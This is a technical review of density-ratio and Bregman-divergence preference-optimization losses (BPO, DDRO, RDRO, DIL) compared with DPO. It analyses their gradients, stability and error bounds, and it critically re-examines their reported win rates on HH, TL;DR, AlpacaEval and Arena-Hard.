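The LSIF margin becomes infinite at time 3.34, when DPO's margin has reached 1.16. Real training is less extreme because the optimizer takes finite steps and all pairs share the same parameters. But even a KLIEP margin of 25.7 is too large, because at β = 0.1 it means the policy has changed the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of more than 10^111.

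A flexible neural network can raise its estimate of the density ratio at every numerator sample without raising it at any denominator sample. This drives the loss towards minus infinity without improving the estimate. Statisticians encountered this problem when they began to estimate density ratios with neural networks, and Kato and Teshima call it train-loss hacking. Simple kernel models are less prone to it because an estimate that is high at one point is also high nearby.

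Preference data with a single label per pair is about the worst case for this kind of overfitting. BPO gets its numerator sample by swapping winners and losers, so unless annotators have disagreed about a pair, each ordering of it appears in only one of the two samples. Then only generalization across pairs limits the estimated ratio.

DIL's losses have a similar problem. Its default LSIF loss contains the term −u for each preferred response. Since a probability can't exceed 1, u can't exceed 1 / π_ref, but that limit may be 10^30 for a response of 100 tokens. This is probably another reason DIL needed to average log-probabilities per token.

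### A floor under the ratio

Kim and colleagues address this by clipping R from below. Once R reaches the floor, the loss is constant and the pair contributes no gradient. For example, a floor of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of log 100, or about 4.6, and a predicted preference of 99%.

Such a floor changes the target policy only slightly. If annotators agree on a pair less than 99% of the time, the comparisons that raise the margin and those that lower it still balance at the correct value. If they agree more often, the margin stops near 4.6, because beyond that point the floor keeps comparisons that match the majority from raising it, while reversed comparisons still lower it.

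The floor also makes the losses more alike on pairs with one label, because each loss pushes the margin up to 4.6 and then stops. SLiC's hinge loss does the same with a threshold of 1. The generator still controls the force below that margin, and the floor does little to moderate it. Just before a margin of 4.6, the force is 0.01 for DPO but 250,000 for SBA with λ = 3, so a single confident pair can determine the direction of a whole training step.

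### The log-sigmoid in DDRO

Higuchi and Suzuki suppress gradient spikes by applying S(x) = log σ(x) to each logistic term in DDRO's loss. The slope of S shrinks as x grows, so a response with a very large loss no longer has a very large gradient. At t = 0.5, the weight on raising a good response changes from 1 to u / (2 + u), and the weight on lowering a bad one changes from u / (2 − u) to u / (4 − u). Neither new weight exceeds 1 for u up to 2.

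The change also moves the minimum of the loss, so the consistency theorem no longer holds. Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely under the reference policy, and A makes up a share q of the good responses and 1 − q of the bad ones. The change moves A's probability at the minimum from q to 3q − 1, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If q is 60%, A's probability becomes 80%, and if q is above two-thirds, it becomes 100%.

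Higuchi and Suzuki expected S to act as a regularizer that keeps the policy near the reference, but this calculation and a later experiment suggest the opposite. When Takahashi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the modified loss, the log-probabilities of both good and bad responses moved far from their reference values, although the gradients were small.

In an ablation, Higuchi and Suzuki compared S(x) = x, which leaves the loss unchanged, with σ(x), log σ(x) and −log σ(−x). Spikes appeared only with S(x) = x. Their absence with −log σ(−x) is puzzling, because its slope lies between 0.5 and 1 whenever the loss is positive, and a weight of 999 would remain almost 999. The spikes may be rare enough for a run to miss them by chance, or they may have an additional cause.

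### Bounding the ratio itself

Relative density-ratio optimization (RDRO), the method of Takahashi and colleagues, keeps DDRO's mixture assumption but estimates a ratio that can't diverge:

p_good / π_ref = p_good / (t · p_good + (1 − t) · p_bad).

Because the denominator contains t · p_good, this ratio lies between 0 and 1/t. The policy's estimate of it is u = π / π_ref.

With the logistic generator, the Bregman loss for this ratio is

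E_ref[log(1 + u)] + E_good[log(1 + 1/u)].

The first average requires samples from the reference policy. DIL has the same logistic loss and uses rejected responses in their place, which changes the target. RDRO instead uses the mixture assumption to split the first average into t times an average over good responses and 1 − t times an average over bad ones. The result is

E_good[(1 + t) log(1 + u) − log u] + (1 − t) E_bad[log(1 + u)].

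Good responses now serve both as samples from the numerator and as a share t of the denominator. If the mixture assumption holds, the loss is lowest at π = p_good.

Kato and Teshima's remedy for train-loss hacking is closely related to RDRO. They assume a known upper bound on the true ratio and use it to include each numerator sample in the denominator term with a small weight. With the logistic generator and a bound of 1/t, this gives the same loss for good responses as RDRO. They then estimate the rest of the denominator term by subtraction and prevent the estimate from becoming negative. RDRO can skip that step because it estimates the rest from bad responses.

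DDRO's stabilizing function, log(1 + u), is the softplus of log u, log(1 + exp(log u)). Takahashi and colleagues say that it therefore arises naturally in their loss, since log σ(x) is minus the softplus of −x. The similarity is mostly notational, because DDRO applies the function to terms that are already logistic losses, whereas in RDRO the softplus is the logistic loss.

### What the bound does to the gradient

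Differentiating the RDRO loss gives a weight of (1 − tu) / (1 + u) on raising the probability of a good response and (1 − t)u / (1 + u) on lowering the probability of a bad one. The table compares these weights with DDRO's at t = 0.5. Each cell lists the weight for a good response, then the weight for a bad one.

| u | DDRO, original loss | DDRO with log-sigmoid | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.03 | 0.86 and 0.05 |
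| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 1 and 19 | 0.49 and 0.90 | 0.02 and 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 and undefined | 0.67 and undefined | −0.20 and 0.40 |

The push on a good response vanishes at u = 1/t and reverses beyond it, so training keeps good responses near or below 1/t times their reference probability. This also solves the problem of single labels, at least for good responses, because the loss on a good response that appears once in the data is lowest at a finite value, u = 1/t. A bad response has no such stopping point, but the push on it fades as its probability falls.

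Takahashi and colleagues treat t as a regularization parameter and leave out the KL penalty. The regularization is strong because p_good can't exceed π_ref / t, so the KL divergence of the target from the reference is at most log(1/t). At t = 0.5, the bound is one bit for a whole response of any length.

RDRO's weights always lie between −1 and 1. Ordinary gradient clipping doesn't limit the weights of individual examples. It shortens the batch gradient after the examples have been added up, without changing its direction. Consider a batch of 128 responses in which one has a weight of 99 and the rest have weights of 1. If the gradients of their log-probabilities are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the response with weight 99 accounts for almost 99% of the squared length of the sum, both before and after clipping.

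The bounded ratio contributes to these bounded weights, but the logistic generator is also necessary. With LSIF, the weight on a bad response would be (1 − t)u², which is 50 at u = 10 and t = 0.5. Weights can also be bounded without a bounded true ratio, as they are in DPO and in DIL's logistic loss, even though the ratios those losses estimate in practice can be arbitrarily large. RDRO's particular contribution is to achieve this stability while keeping DDRO's target.

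Takahashi and colleagues recorded training curves for Llama 3 8B at t = 0.39. RDRO had larger gradients than either KTO or DDRO with the log-sigmoid, so it was less stable by that measure. They argue that stability should instead mean avoiding gradient explosions and excessive drift from the reference policy, and RDRO did well on both. Their argument seems reasonable, though the curves cover one model and one dataset and don't include DDRO's original loss.

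### Is the error bound really tighter?

For RDRO, Takahashi and colleagues prove that the average over datasets of E_good[(π̂ − p_good)²] is at most

[2 / (tμ)] · [4L(t C_good + (1 − t) C_bad) + D_min].

The symbols mean the same as in DDRO's bound, including μ, the lower limit on h″. DDRO's bound has the leading factor 2(1 − t)² / (t²μa²), where a is the smallest probability of any good response. If a is 2^−100 and everything else is equal, the RDRO bound is about 10^60 times smaller.

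Most of this improvement comes from comparing RDRO with an unnecessarily loose bound for DDRO. As shown earlier, a small change to DDRO's proof removes *a* from the constant and leaves 2(1 − t)² / (t²μ). With the same μ, this is smaller than RDRO's 2 / (tμ) whenever t is above 0.38, and Takahashi and colleagues used t = 0.39 and t = 0.5.

RDRO has an advantage in μ. With the logistic generator, h″ is at least 1/6 if u stays below 2, whereas DDRO's ratio can easily grow until h″ is about one millionth. However, the RDRO theorem requires h″ to exceed μ everywhere, and the logistic generator's h″ approaches zero for large ratios. The true ratio never exceeds 1/t, but a language model's architecture doesn't keep u below that value. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption to cover the loss used in the experiments.

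RDRO's bound also shares a more basic weakness with DDRO's. It measures error by squaring differences between the probabilities of whole responses, which are so small that even the untrained reference policy and a policy that never produces a good response have negligible error. No realistic amount of data would make the bound small enough to distinguish these policies from a perfect one.

The proof contains a better result than the theorem. One of its steps shows that

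E_ref[(u − p_good / π_ref)²] ≤ (2/μ) · (Bregman divergence).

This squared error compares ratios, which don't become tiny for long texts. A policy that gives every response a tenth of its correct ratio has an error of at least 0.81. Takahashi and colleagues multiply the squared error by π_ref², which makes it negligible, and then replace π_ref² with 1 on the other side of the inequality.

Without that step, one can show that if u stays below 2 and t = 0.5, the probabilities that the policy and p_good assign to any set of responses differ by at most the square root of 3D, where D is the Bregman divergence. For example, if D = 0.01, the policy's probability of giving a rude response is within about 17 percentage points of the probability under p_good, averaged over prompts.

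No one knows how many labels are needed to make D that small. Like the proof of DDRO's theorem, this proof measures complexity on raw probabilities although the loss depends on ratios, and it omits the very large factor of 1 / π_ref that converts probabilities into ratios. The sample loss in the proof also contains the true ratio, which nobody can compute, but that gap looks easier to repair.

### Does the preferred response keep its probability?

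Even when the loss is stable, training can make the preferred response less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which grows whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the preferred one. At β = 0.1, the margin is 1 if the preferred response gains 5 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 5, but also if they lose 20 and 30 respectively. Researchers have often observed both responses losing probability and call this likelihood displacement.

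Chen and colleagues explain it with a formula for a single pair. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Let d_w be the loss's weight on raising the preferred response and d_l its weight on lowering the rejected one. With very small training steps, the log-probability of the preferred response changes at a rate of

d_w · ‖s_w‖² − d_l · ⟨s_w, s_l⟩,

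and that of the rejected response at a rate of

d_w · ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l · ‖s_l‖².

The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is usually positive, because two responses to the same prompt tend to share words and style. Pushing the rejected response down then drags the preferred one down too. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the preferred response holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls exactly when

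ρ · ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖.

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses lose probability, and above it both gain.

For DPO, d_w / d_l is always 1. If the two gradients are equally long, this ratio lies inside the band. But if ρ = 0.8 and the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen response's, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.9, so the ratio falls below it and DPO lowers the probability of both responses.

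Every BPO loss depends on a pair of responses only through its margin, so d_w / d_l is 1 for every generator h. Chen and colleagues are therefore mistaken to group BPO with DIL and DDRO as losses that treat the two responses separately. Changing h alters how much one pair counts relative to another, but within a pair BPO protects the preferred response no better than DPO does.

Losses with separate terms for the two responses behave differently. The table shows d_w / d_l when the probabilities of both responses have fallen to the same multiple u of their reference values, with t = 0.5 for DDRO and RDRO.

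| Loss | u = 1 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and every BPO loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DDRO with log-sigmoid | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| DIL, with any of its three generators | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| DDRO with the original loss, and RDRO | 1 | 3 | 19 |

All of them start at 1, so if DPO would lower the preferred response's probability in the first step, they would too. But as both responses become less likely, the balance shifts towards the preferred one until its probability stops falling. The shift comes early, since a fall to u = 0.1 is a drop of only 0.8% per token over 300 tokens. The log-sigmoid removes most of this correction. With the LSIF generator, DIL can also lose the correction if the preferred response falls much further than the rejected one, because the weight on the preferred response is then close to zero.

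The experiments only partly support this. On Mistral 7B, Chen and colleagues found that DIL's logistic loss stayed inside the band and lowered the rejected response while preserving the preferred one. On Pythia 2.8B, DDRO left the band and did not do both. On Mistral, DDRO collapsed, averaging 16.5 over six benchmarks, compared with about 36 for most other methods, and scoring zero on both mathematics tests. The paper lists the original loss's weights for DDRO. If the researchers trained with that loss, gradient spikes could explain the collapse.

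On Mistral, DPO scored exactly the same as the collapsed DDRO model on three benchmarks, with two of the scores close to chance, but it scored a normal 37.6 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. One model is unlikely to produce both results, so an evaluation error seems possible.

Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, a correction that works with any of these losses. It rescales the two gradients so that d_w / d_l equals ‖s_l‖ / ‖s_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. It estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer, which raised training time on Mistral from about 11 hours to 11.4. The average score rose to 36.4 for DPO and 36.3 for DDRO. For methods that already worked, the average changed by less than half a point on Mistral, and the largest gain on Qwen 2.5 7B was 1.3 points.

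If this correction used the exact gradient lengths for each pair, it would leave DPO's target unchanged. Swapping the winner and loser also swaps their scaling factors, so the updates from the two possible outcomes still point in exactly opposite directions and balance at the same margin. In practice, the method uses moving averages over many pairs, which can shift the balance.

Whether a falling probability is a fault depends on the target policy. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, DPO's target raises the probability of a response only if its reward is more than five standard deviations above the mean, which is true of about one response in 3.5 million. Nearly every preferred response in a real dataset should therefore become less likely. If the target is p_good instead, the average of log u over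 preferred responses is the KL divergence of p_good from the reference policy, which is never negative. A general decline in the probability of preferred responses is therefore a sign of failure for DDRO and RDRO, but for DPO it can be progress towards the target. Even then, a few thousand pairs contain very little information about which unseen responses should receive the probability that the preferred ones lose.

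## Results on alignment benchmarks

The main tests of BPO, DDRO and RDRO use a language model as judge to compare the trained policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's response. It doesn't measure how close the policy is to its target, so a loss with the wrong target can still produce a higher win rate than one with the right target.

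### What the benchmarks measure

Anthropic-HH is a collection of dialogues in which annotators chose the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. In the tests below, the trained model writes its own reply, and GPT-4 compares it with the reply annotators preferred. GPT-4 is instructed to judge only which reply is more helpful, so the score doesn't measure harmlessness. TL;DR is a similar test in which the model summarizes a Reddit post.

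AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard has 500 harder queries. On both, GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's responses against those of a baseline, which is GPT-4 Turbo itself on AlpacaEval 2 and an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. Judge models tend to favor long responses, so AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the estimated effect of length. The HH and TL;DR win rates are not corrected for length.

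GPT-4's judgments can be odd. In one HH example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks what to do about a foreigner whose accent is hard to understand. The BPO model's suggestions include asking "the person in charge of the foreign country in question". GPT-4 preferred this reply to the dataset's more sensible one because it listed more options, and did so whichever reply came first.

### BPO on dialogue

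For the HH experiments, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies and then trained it for one epoch with each loss. They used the same learning rate, batch size and β (0.1) for every loss. The table gives win rates and predictive entropy, which measures how varied the model's replies are.

| Loss | Win rate against preferred replies | Win rate against SFT model | Entropy |
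|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 33.5% | – | 3.508 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 |
| f-DPO, α-divergence | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.125 |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.723 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.369 |
| f-PO, Jeffrey | 51.5% | 68.0% | 2.436 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.531 |
| f-PO, α-divergence | 52.0% | 75.5% | 2.298 |
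| f-PO, reverse KL (EXO) | 49.5% | 70.5% | 2.321 |
| BPO, Basu | 51.0% | 75.5% | 2.803 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.901 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.908 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.010 |

SBA had the highest win rates and higher entropy than DPO. It also beat DPO on two other measures of diversity, which count repeated phrases across replies and distinct words within a reply. The f-DPO and f-PO losses mostly improved either win rate or diversity and worsened the other. For example, f-PO with the Jensen–Shannon divergence had a win rate against the preferred replies 6 points higher than DPO's but produced less varied text.

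This comparison is a little unfair to f-DPO. Its margin contains β times f′(π / π_ref), so the same β lets the policy move very different amounts from the reference under different divergences. With a forward KL penalty at β = 0.1, the target policy stays close to the reference policy, and the trained model did too. Its win rate was 1 point above the SFT model's, and its entropy was only slightly lower. A smaller β would have moved it further. DPO's trade-off between win rate and diversity also depends on β, and the table shows only one point on it.

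### How large is the noise?

The win rates come from 100 randomly chosen test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of replies twice, with the order swapped, so SBA's 57.0% is 114 wins out of 200 and DPO's 48.5% is 97. The standard error of a win rate is 5 points if the two judgements of a pair always agree, and 3.5 if they are as independent as judgements on separate prompts. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of 5 to 7 points, or somewhat less because they share prompts and opponents. SBA's lead over DPO is 8.5 points, or 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors.

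The experiments also allow a rough check on the noise. SBA is Basu's power divergence divided by 4(1 + λ), so at the same λ the two losses differ only by a constant factor. KLIEP is 4 times SBA at λ = 0, and LSIF is 8 times SBA at λ = 1. The table gives the win rates against the preferred replies.

| λ | Basu, unscaled | SBA | Ratio of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.0% | 48.0% | 2 |
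| 0 | 48.5% | 53.5% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 52.5% | 6 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 56.5% | 8 |
| 1.2 | failed | 57.0% | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | failed | 53.5% | 10 |
| 2 | failed | 47.0% | 12 |
| 3 | failed | 46.0% | 16 |

Rescaling raised KLIEP's win rate by 5 points and LSIF's by 6. RMSprop, the optimizer in these runs, should cancel most of a constant factor in the loss. So either these differences are largely noise, or the scale of the loss matters about as much as the generator does. If the scale does matter that much, part of SBA's lead over DPO could come from a scale that happens to suit the learning rate.

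The 57.0% is also the best score from eight values of λ. If all eight models were equally good, the best of eight independent scores would exceed their average by 5 to 7 points through noise alone. The eight scores average 51.8%, so the actual gap is 5.3 points. The scores rise and fall fairly smoothly with λ, which is still some reason to believe in an effect, but a fair estimate of its size would need new prompts not used to choose λ.

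Kim and colleagues also chose the α of f-DPO's α-divergence from four values by win rate, so both SBA and f-DPO had some tuning, while DPO had none.

They then replaced the logistic generator in f-DPO with SBA. The win rate rose from 52.0% to 55.0% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and from 34.5% to 39.5% with forward KL. These gains are within the noise, and they again depend on choosing among several values of λ. At λ = 1, which was nearly the best value with DPO's ratio, SBA scored below the logistic generator for both divergences, with 48.5% for Jensen–Shannon and 31.5% for forward KL.

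### BPO on summarization

BPO's largest lead over DPO is on TL;DR. Kim and colleagues started with a public 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model already fine-tuned for summarization and trained it on 93,000 comparisons with β = 0.5. For f-DPO, f-PO and BPO, they used the variants with the highest win rates on HH.

| Loss | Win rate against preferred summaries | Win rate against SFT model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
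| DPO | 47.0% | 63.0% | 0.276 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 46.0% | 60.5% | 0.258 |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 52.5% | 70.5% | 0.302 |
| BPO, SBA | 61.0% | 71.0% | 0.318 |

These scores are for a sampling temperature of 0.25, which makes the output fairly predictable and so explains the low entropies. BPO also led at the other temperatures tested. The test again used 100 prompts, so BPO's 14-point lead over DPO is 2 to 2.8 standard errors, and chance is a less likely explanation than on HH. The lead over f-PO is less certain, because it is 8.5 points when measured against the preferred summaries but only half a point against the SFT model.

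Why BPO won is less clear. Kim and colleagues link SBA's gains on HH to the emphasis that larger values of λ put on confident pairs. But on TL;DR they used λ = −0.5, which scored 48.0% on HH, no better than DPO. At that value SBA is the exponential loss, which puts little emphasis on confident pairs, so that emphasis can't explain much of the TL;DR result. The exponential loss may suit summarization better, or the floor under R, which stops training on a pair once the margin reaches 3.7, may help.

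### BPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

The best-known BPO result is a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Kim and colleagues described this in 2025 as the highest score they knew of for a preference-trained model based on Llama 3 8B. They trained the model on a version of UltraFeedback adapted to it. The table compares the BPO model with the starting model and some of the other methods.

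| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| SLiC | 33.9% | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| KTO | 34.1% | 32.1% | 27.3% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| BPO, with SimPO's ratio | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

BPO leads DPO by 7.7 points in the first column, but this BPO model uses SimPO's ratio. SimPO with its usual logistic loss already leads DPO by 5.5 points, so the new generator can account for at most the remaining 2.2 points.

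BPO leads SimPO by 4 points in raw win rate, which may be partly because the BPO model's responses were about 6% longer. The standard error of BPO's raw win rate is 1.5 points. If SimPO's is similar and the length-controlled scores are about as noisy, the length-controlled difference of 2.2 points is about one standard error. A difference of this size would reach two standard errors with roughly 3,000 prompts instead of 805, though fewer might be enough if the two models succeed and fail on the same prompts.

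On Arena-Hard, the 95% interval for BPO runs from 35.5% to 39.7%. SimPO (36.5%) and IPO (36.6%) fall inside that interval, and DPO (35.2%) falls just below it.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with Mistral-7B, where the weaker starting model leaves more room for improvement.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
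| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| SimPO | 21.4% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| BPO, with SimPO's ratio | 23.7% | 20.9% | 16.9% |

BPO again gains about 2 points over SimPO after the length correction, but almost nothing on the raw win rate or on Arena-Hard. This time its responses were 7% shorter. The length-controlled gain was about the same on both models, which is mildly encouraging, though both differences are close to the noise.

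With DPO's ratio, BPO raised the length-controlled score on Mistral from 15.1% to 19.1%. This is the larger gain, and it is also the closer test of the theory because BPO's guarantee covers DPO's ratio but not SimPO's.

### What else differed between BPO and the baselines

Kim and colleagues copied the baseline scores on these benchmarks from the papers that introduced SimPO and f-PO instead of training the baselines themselves. For the Mistral test with DPO's ratio, they trained BPO in a setup based on another project, Zephyr, while the DPO score comes from the SimPO paper, so some of the 4-point gain may come from the learning rate or other details of the setup. Rerunning DPO in the same code would settle this with one training run of less than ten hours.

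All benchmark runs used λ = −0.5, in one case mixed with the logistic loss. The results are therefore mainly evidence about the exponential loss and do not test the KLIEP or LSIF generators.

When using SimPO's ratio, Kim and colleagues also kept R between 0.01 and 100 on Llama and between 0.01 and 30 on Mistral. Below the lower limit, a pair is already well separated. Above the upper limit, the policy strongly prefers the rejected response, and the loss no longer corrects this. Some of these pairs may be mislabelled, so ignoring them could improve the model. The usual SimPO loss has no such limits, and no run adds them to it.

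The f-PO score of 45.3% on Llama cannot be compared fairly with BPO's because the f-PO model was trained on an older version of the data. SimPO scored 44.7% when trained on that version and 53.7% on the newer one. The relevant figure is f-PO's 0.6-point gain over SimPO on the same data.

### DDRO against KTO, BCO and DPO

Higuchi and Suzuki started from three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, apparently without supervised fine-tuning first. They trained on two datasets derived from UltraFeedback. UF-G contains single responses labelled good or bad. UF-B contains pairs of responses, which they split into single responses for DDRO and kept intact for DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

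| Model | KTO, UF-G | BCO, UF-G | DDRO, UF-G | DPO, UF-B | DDRO, UF-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 73.6% | 42.8% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.1% | 49.3% | 57.4% | 58.9% | 67.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73.4% | 64.7% | 59.9% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | 66.4% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 59.7% |

The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Even a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters usually beats the opponent, so the opponent must have been far weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. These percentages therefore can't be compared with BPO's.

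The paper describes KTO as slightly ahead of DDRO on this benchmark, but the gap is 14 to 15 points on every model. KTO may have scored higher because it learned more in its one epoch, with a learning rate ten times as high as DDRO's. Higuchi and Suzuki took each existing method's rate from that method's own paper.

DDRO scored 3 to 5 points higher than KTO on all four models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. DDRO's scores ranged from 21.9% to 23.4%, and KTO's from 17.0% to 19.6%. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. BCO came close to DDRO, within half a point on two models.

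The Pythia models are too weak for the remaining benchmarks to be informative. On MMLU, which consists of four-option multiple-choice questions, they score 24% to 26% with every method, about the same as guessing. They solve 2% to 3% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K, while LLaMA 7B solves 9.9% with DDRO, 8.2% with BCO and 5.9% with KTO.

DDRO beats DPO on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points. With 805 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is at most 2.5 points, and the lead recurs on four models, so the result is fairly solid for this setup. It is also a little surprising, since splitting the pairs throws information away. A possible explanation is that splitting doubles the number of examples in an epoch, so with the same batch size DDRO would take twice as many training steps as DPO, if a batch counts a pair as one example, as is usual. The lead is not evidence for the consistency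 theorem, because Higuchi and Suzuki trained with the log-sigmoid version of the loss, which has a different target.

### RDRO and a second test of DDRO

Takahashi and colleagues compared RDRO with KTO and DDRO on instruction-tuned models, training each one with three random seeds. Besides UF-G, they used MIX-14K, which consists of split pairs, and they trained DPO and SimPO on the original pairs. The table gives average length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent.

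| Data and method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G, KTO | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| UF-G, DDRO | 5.4% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| UF-G, RDRO | 5.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K, KTO | 5.3% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| MIX-14K, DDRO | 5.2% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| MIX-14K, RDRO | 5.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Original pairs, DPO | 7.1% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
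| Original pairs, SimPO | 6.6% | 12.6% | 9.8% | 15.9% |

On UF-G, RDRO has the highest average on every model, and its leads on the two Llama models are statistically significant. On MIX-14K, it is about level with DDRO. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that MIX-14K is easier because every prompt has both a good and a bad response, which leaves less room for the methods to differ.

The significance tests use the variation between seeds, which is small, often 0.1 to 0.3 points. All runs use the same 805 prompts, so the tests leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which is probably about 1 point for scores in this range, judging by the standard errors for Mistral in the BPO tests. RDRO's lead of 1.7 points over DDRO on Llama 8B is clear for these prompts but might be smaller or larger on others.

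RDRO's lead over KTO on the same model is as large as 8 points partly because KTO's training went wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, this KTO model scored only 19%, compared with 62% for DDRO and 70% for RDRO. The KTO model trained on MIX-14K scored 67%, so KTO seems to have damaged Llama 8B on UF-G, and it did so with every seed. Avoiding this damage is still a point in RDRO's favor.

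In the DDRO paper, KTO led DDRO on UF-G by 14 to 15 points, while here DDRO leads by 6 points on Llama 8B and is level with KTO on the Qwen models. The two comparisons used different judges, opponents and starting models. They also used different learning rates. Takahashi and colleagues set 5 · 10^−7 for every method, a tenth of KTO's rate in the DDRO paper. It would be risky to expect either order to hold in a third setup, and DDRO collapsed when Chen and colleagues reran it on Mistral 7B.

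How RDRO compares with paired methods depends on the model family. On Qwen 3B, DPO reaches 12.4% and RDRO 8.8%, although both learned from the same annotations. On Llama 3B, DPO reaches 10.1% and RDRO 12.7%. All of these runs were short. With a batch size of 128, MIX-14K provides about 105 training steps, and the original pairs provide about half as many if each pair counts as one example. With so few steps, a single learning rate for all methods may suit one loss on Qwen and another on Llama.

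Takahashi and colleagues varied t, the assumed share of good responses. On UF-G, RDRO scored above DDRO at every value they tried, so its advantage there doesn't depend on one particular choice of t.

Their AlpacaEval tables omit the models before training, so one can't tell how much any of the methods improved them. In the BPO tests, the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 26.0% of comparisons, more than the 17.3% of the RDRO model here, but the scores aren't comparable because Takahashi and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent.

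### The imitation-learning method

Xiao and colleagues present DIL as an improvement on earlier methods for dialogue, summarization and models trained on UltraFeedback. Its results are hard to attribute to density-ratio estimation, because DIL separates the terms for the two responses and also, like SimPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens. In the Llama tests above, SimPO used an ordinary logistic loss and scored 5.5 points higher than DPO. A useful control for DIL would be a margin loss with the same averaging, or DIL's loss with summed log-probabilities, if training remains stable without the averaging.

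### Tuning and model size

None of the experiments with BPO, DDRO and RDRO tuned both β and the learning rate for every loss. Kim and colleagues held both fixed on HH and TL;DR, which isolates the effect of the loss but favors whichever loss suits those settings. Higuchi and Suzuki used published learning rates, which were chosen for other models and datasets. Tang and colleagues varied β in their summarization experiments and found that β mattered more than the choice among six margin losses.

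Using the same β for all generators within BPO is a reasonable starting point because they share DPO's target. Using the same learning rate is harder to justify because their gradients are similar in size early in training but very different later. A rate that is right for DPO may be too high for SBA at λ = 1.2 and too low for SBA at λ = −0.5.

The largest models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters. Larger models may fit the preference data more closely, which could shrink the differences between losses that share a target. Larger models could also push more pairs to extreme margins, where the generators differ most.
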